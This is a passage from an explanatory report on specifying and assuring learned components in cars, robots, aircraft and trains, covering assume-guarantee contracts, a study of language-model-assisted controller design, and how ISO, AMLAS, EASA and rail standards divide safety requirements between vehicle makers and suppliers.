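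The manufacturer can still write a contract for the whole model, but it then has to treat the car as a black box and can't reduce the number of trials by testing parts separately. In BMW's second example, that means about 2 million trials instead of a few thousand. Retraining any part of the model also changes the whole component, so the evidence for it has to change too.

Another approach is to surround the model with simpler components that have their own contracts. In the architecture that Werling and colleagues describe, a "comfort channel" normally drives the car, and the three sensor channels check whether it keeps a safe distance. If the comfort channel does not respond sufficiently to a hazard, the voting system brakes. The comfort channel is therefore not safety-critical. An end-to-end model could replace it, and the safety argument would depend on the sensor channels, the voting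 system and the brakes.

Those channels contain neural networks too, so this moves the problem to components with clearer interfaces but does not remove it. The end-to-end model also determines which situations the checking channels face. If it often approaches obstacles late and fast, the channels have less distance in which to detect them, and their measured miss rates may no longer apply. The emergency brake covers only hazards that braking can resolve.

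### A component that a language model supplies

Contracts can also define a task for an AI system that builds a component, as in an example Damera and colleagues published in October 2026. They call their approach "agentic" because a language model writes or selects part of a robot's software. The model works only at design time, and the robot then runs the resulting program unchanged.

Damera and colleagues use the quotient to calculate what a robot's controller must do when perception, localisation and the drive are already fixed. The robot has to cross a warehouse and stop at a dock while staying at least 0.40 metres from a worker who walks across its path. The result contains the mission itself and three limits on turning speed, one for each fixed component.

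The controller does not have access to the true distance to the worker, so they restate the requirement in terms of quantities it does have. They add up the worst-case errors, including perception's 0.30 metres and the furthest the robot and the worker could have moved since the report. When the robot drives at its top speed of 0.5 m/s and the report is as old as permitted, the reported distance must be at least about 1.6 metres to ensure a true distance of at least 0.40 metres. Like the union bound, this method needs no assumption about which errors occur together, but it can be stricter than necessary.

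They tested the requirement on 384 possible controllers, using a simple simulation in which the other components could perform as badly as their contracts allow. The calculated requirement accepted 12 controllers, all of them safe. A requirement that stated only the mission and assumed perfect reports from the other components accepted 112, of which 88 were unsafe. The other 24 were safe, but the calculated requirement rejected at least 12 of them because it adds the worst errors together.

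Damera and colleagues then ran selected controllers in a more detailed simulator, but not on a physical robot. The controller that the language model chose under the calculated requirement succeeded in all 30 standard runs, which supports a failure rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence. An unsafe controller, chosen under the mission-only requirement, also succeeded in all 30. The researchers also searched for a setting in which the other components worked near their limits. In that setting, the robot came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs with the unsafe controller, once to within 0.14 metres, although every other component met its contract. With the controller chosen under the calculated requirement, it did not come too close in any of four runs.

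Another test shows why the requirement should include the turning limits. One controller turned at 1.2 radians a second before docking, which is above the limit for localisation. In all nine runs, the robot reported that it had reached the dock when it was about 26 centimetres away. This controller had passed a test that used ideal stand-ins for the other components.

The results provide less evidence about whether a language model can write a component to a contract. The 27-billion-parameter model never wrote a controller that passed the tests for its own task, so the researchers had it choose from the menu instead. It did write part of the perception software successfully, after a first run in the detailed simulator revealed a problem with missing lidar data that the simpler tests had not covered. The model also chose a safe controller from the menu when the researchers described the task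 in ordinary language and included the other components' limits. The advantage of the quotient is that software can calculate those limits and update them when a neighbouring contract changes. In an earlier version of the test, the researchers doubled the permitted age of perception's reports to 0.80 seconds. No controller then met the calculated requirement, although 12 were still safe, while the same 120 as before met the mission-only requirement.

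## What do safety standards ask developers to state?

Safety standards and official guidance already call for most of the information in a detector's contract, but they usually spread it across a description of the operational design domain (ODD), a list of safety requirements, data requirements and an assurance case.

### Road vehicles

Four documents from the standards organisation ISO cover different parts of the problem.

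| Document | Risks it covers | What it contributes to a contract |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | Integrity levels, and assumptions about other parts of the car |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | Conditions of use, triggering conditions and acceptance criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Both kinds of risk, for AI components | Input conditions, dataset requirements, metrics and thresholds |
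| ISO/TS 5083 | The safety of a whole automated driving system | Vehicle-level requirements, from which the detector's guarantee follows |

ISO 26262 gives numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour at the strictest integrity level. Those targets don't apply to functional insufficiencies. Under ISO 21448, developers have to look for the conditions that trigger these insufficiencies and set a criterion for the remaining risk, but they choose the value themselves.

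ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It also applies to systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance but needs no information about surrounding traffic. Its chapters cover how to define the input space, develop dataset requirements, choose metrics and thresholds, and combine numerical targets with qualitative arguments. These topics include most of what a detector's contract needs.

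ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to build an assurance argument for each project but sets no minimum performance for a detector. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk. Two suppliers could therefore both follow the document while one guarantees 93% recall and the other 99%. The vehicle maker has to use its own hazard analysis to work out which is enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves that analysis to the other three documents.

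ISO's August 2024 draft contains an example argument with assurance claim points, like those Burton and colleagues proposed in 2019. One of these points supports an assumption, so developers who follow the example have to justify that assumption as well as state it. The details may change, because ISO marked the published document for revision in February 2026.

### From a safety requirement to a data set

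*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to translate a requirement on the vehicle into requirements on a model and its data. AMLAS is voluntary guidance from the University of York. It has six stages, and the first three cover this translation.

In the first stage, engineers assign safety requirements to the component without referring to machine learning. They consider other sensors and anyone who can intervene, since either may reduce what the component has to achieve. The second stage is to turn these requirements into measurable ones for the model, which must cover both performance and robustness. In the third stage, developers specify the data they need to train and test the model. The table applies these stages to the earlier pedestrian crossing example.

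| Requirement on | Example |
|---|---|
| The component | From 50 metres away, identify people on or close to the crossing in their correct position |
| The model's performance | Locate the specified feature within 5 pixels, and identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
| The model's robustness | Perform as required in the defined range of lighting, whatever a person's pose |
| Relevance of the data | The camera position in the images is representative of the vehicle |
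| Completeness of the data | Images from all times of day, including rural roads lit by headlights and streets with lamps |
| Accuracy of the data | Labellers mark the part of each person that is closest to the road |

Each translation can lose part of the original requirement. With the lens described earlier (f = 2,000), an error of 5 pixels to the side shifts the estimated position of a person 50 metres away by only 12.5 cm. But if the software calculates distance from the position of the feet, and the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, an error of 5 pixels upward puts the same person at 54.5 metres. The model would meet its requirement, but the 4.5-metre error would be about nine times the 50 cm tolerance.

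The accuracy figure also needs a definition. If it means the share of images in which the detector is right about whether anyone is present, and people appear in 5% of images, then a detector that never reports anyone is 95% accurate and passes. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure and require developers to validate the translated requirements. Developers can ask experts to review them or simulate a vehicle whose component meets the requirements exactly as written. Simulating a component that makes the largest permitted errors would reveal both problems.

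AMLAS also requires data to be balanced across relevant features. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model that predicts acute kidney failure, whose training data came from patients who were 93.6% male. A balance requirement would have exposed this imbalance, but it does not replace an operational profile.

Developers must state any assumptions they discover, either in the description of the environment or as additional safety requirements. The largest assumption is that the system's engineers assigned the right requirements to the component. The argument starts from this assumption, and the assurance case for the whole vehicle has to support it.

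### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out similar steps in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. A company seeking approval should record the component's safety, functional and interface requirements, define the parameters of the component's ODD, and trace those parameters to the conditions in which the whole system operates. Some parameters, such as image blur from a vibrating camera, appear only at the component level.

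A model's operating range can differ from that of the component containing it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learned function for take-off. The component has to work at altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and at speeds up to Mach 0.4, which is 40% of the speed of sound. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so the model covers only altitudes from zero upwards. In contract terms, the model's assumption is stronger than the one the component is allowed to make. Other software in the component therefore has to recognise an airfield below sea level and handle the take-off without the model.

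Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant to exclude them, the limit is a valid assumption, and the operator must not use the function on such aircraft. If the designers forgot them, the requirement is wrong, and this may become clear only in operation.

Kaakai and colleagues describe an ODD by its parameters, their permitted ranges and, "when relevant", how often values occur. These frequencies are nearly always relevant for a learned component whose failure rate is an average. They also name two kinds of misleading data. An inlier is an error that looks normal, such as an altitude of 3,000 feet that someone entered as 914, its value in metres. A novelty should be outside the ODD but lies within every listed range, because the list lacks a parameter that would exclude it. For example, if an ODD lists only rain and fog, wildfire smoke would produce novelties.

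EASA's guidance also covers what component developers should report back to the system's engineers. Developers may find, for example, that their model needs a sharper image than anyone specified. EASA calls this need a derived requirement if it does not trace back to a higher-level requirement. The company should pass all derived requirements to the system's engineers and determine whether those requirements affect the safety assessment. Otherwise, the camera team might never learn that the detector depends on a stiffer mounting.

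Showing that the data cover the ODD is harder than listing its parameters. Stefani (2026) identifies a gap between the ODD, which is often just a list, and a practical demonstration that the data cover it. Kaakai and colleagues expect a model to behave correctly at the corners of its ODD, where parameters reach their limits together. An ODD with two independent ranges has 4 corners, and one with 20 has more than a million. Stefani describes proof of completeness as mandatory under EASA's guidelines, but EASA's concept paper is guidance, worded in terms of what companies "should" do.

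Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Companies could comment on it until 12 August.

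The industry standard that should supply much of the missing detail is also unfinished. The European standards body EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324, and SAE International will publish it as ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, had given a target of June 2026. That draft had already drawn about 1,800 comments in a first ballot.

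That draft covers only supervised models that stop learning before release. It also excludes components at the two most demanding of aviation's five assurance levels, where a failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. A camera-based landing system at one of those levels could not use the first issue, no matter how good its perception contract was.

The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. It also treats safety in machine learning as performance at agreed thresholds, so a detector known to miss 1% of runway markings can still count as correct if its requirement permits that rate, as under Li and colleagues' stochastic contracts.

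### Railways

Rail standards offer much less help. In their review, *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) found that some standards mention AI but do not explain when or how to use it. They expect the rail industry to adapt methods used for cars and aircraft.

Analyses disagree even on the required performance. The German research project safe.trAIn considers a failure probability of 1% per demand appropriate for perception. By the rule of three from earlier, about 300 independent encounters without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence. Other analyses arrive at different targets, some much stricter.

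Human drivers are an obvious standard of comparison, but their performance is hard to quantify. A simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours leads to a demanding target, but one study in the review found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. That figure can't be compared directly with a 1% detection failure rate, because a train may be unable to stop in time even after the driver sees the obstacle.

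Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the ODD into many small "micro-ODDs", each with its own requirement. Developers would check that every micro-ODD is properly represented in the training data and that the model performs well enough in it. This is similar to the separate contracts for each situation in CUBICS, and it also requires more evidence. If a train's ODD had 50 micro-ODDs and each needed its own evidence for the 1% limit, the 300 encounters would become 15,000. This is a research proposal that railways have not yet adopted as a standard.

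### One detector, two vehicles

ISO 26262 has two arrangements for purchased components. In a development interface agreement, the customer and supplier record who does which safety work and what information they will exchange. If the supplier develops a component before it has a customer, the component is a "safety element out of context", and the supplier records the requirements and surroundings it has assumed. Each vehicle maker then has to check that these assumptions hold for its own vehicle. If one doesn't, someone has to change the component or the vehicle. The supplier's assumptions work much like those in an assume-guarantee contract, although ISO 26262 was not written with learned components in mind.

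Under EASA's guidance, a company that outsources image labelling should decide what data quality the supplier has to achieve. EASA also recommends that experts in both the component and the surrounding system review the ODD's parameters.

These rules do not settle who should state every assumption about a learned detector. The table shows a recommended division that assigns each assumption to the party that can observe or control it. Its figures come from examples in earlier sections.

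| Statement | Who should state it | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|
| The car needs people reported at 50 metres | Vehicle maker, from speed and braking | Vehicle maker, in tests of the whole car |
| The detector misses at most 7% of people at that distance | Supplier | Supplier, with a separate test by the vehicle maker |
| The camera is 1.5 metres above the road, with f at least 2,000 | Supplier | Vehicle maker, on the finished car |
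| At most 5% of encounters with people occur in fog | Vehicle maker, from fleet records | Vehicle maker, during operation |
| This type of network can reach the 7% limit | Supplier, with results from pilot models | Vehicle maker, before it fixes the design of the brakes |
| A person on a scooter or sledge counts as a person | Both, in the labelling instructions | Vehicle maker, on a sample of labels |

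For the separate test in the second row, the vehicle maker can record its own images on streets in the markets where it expects to sell the car, and keep them from the supplier.

Suppose the vehicle maker wants to put the same detector, with unchanged software, in a delivery van. The van's camera sits 2.2 metres above the road, so the assumption about mounting height is false and the supplier's original test report does not support the guarantee for the van.

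Unless someone corrects the camera height in the software, the van will estimate that a person 50 metres away is only about 34 metres away and brake too early. Even with the correction, the images will show people from an angle the network was not trained on. Images from a low car are therefore unsuitable for developing the van's detector under AMLAS's relevance requirement. The supplier can widen the assumption by training and testing with images from both heights, or the vehicle maker can mount the camera lower.

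The van also brakes less sharply, at 5 m/s² compared with the car's 6. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, detection at 50 metres allows the car to drive at up to about 78 km/h, but the van at only 72. The supplier could not have found this problem, because the detector meets its guarantee. The vehicle maker can find the problem only if it kept the calculation that led to the 50 metres.

Finally, delivery vans may start work before dawn, when fog is more common. If more than 5% of their encounters with people are in fog, the supplier has to recalculate the overall miss rate for the new profile. It can do this without new images if it measured the miss rate for each situation separately and those measurements still apply to the higher camera. If it reported only one average for the car, it has to go back to the original test data.
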